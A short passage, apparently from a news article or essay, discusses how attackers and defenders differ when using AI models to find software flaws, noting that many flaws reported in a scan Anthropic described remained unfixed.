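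Defenders have some advantages, since an AI company can scan its own code before release and give its agents access to internal logs. An outsider may never see the code and would have to break in to read the logs. But false alarms are much less of a burden for attackers. An attacker with 100 suspected flaws needs only one to work, whereas a security team has to examine all 100 and repair every real one without breaking the product. An attacker with a similar model could also rediscover flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed. In the scan that Anthropic's speaker described, about 1,500 of the 1,600 reported flaws were still unfixed.
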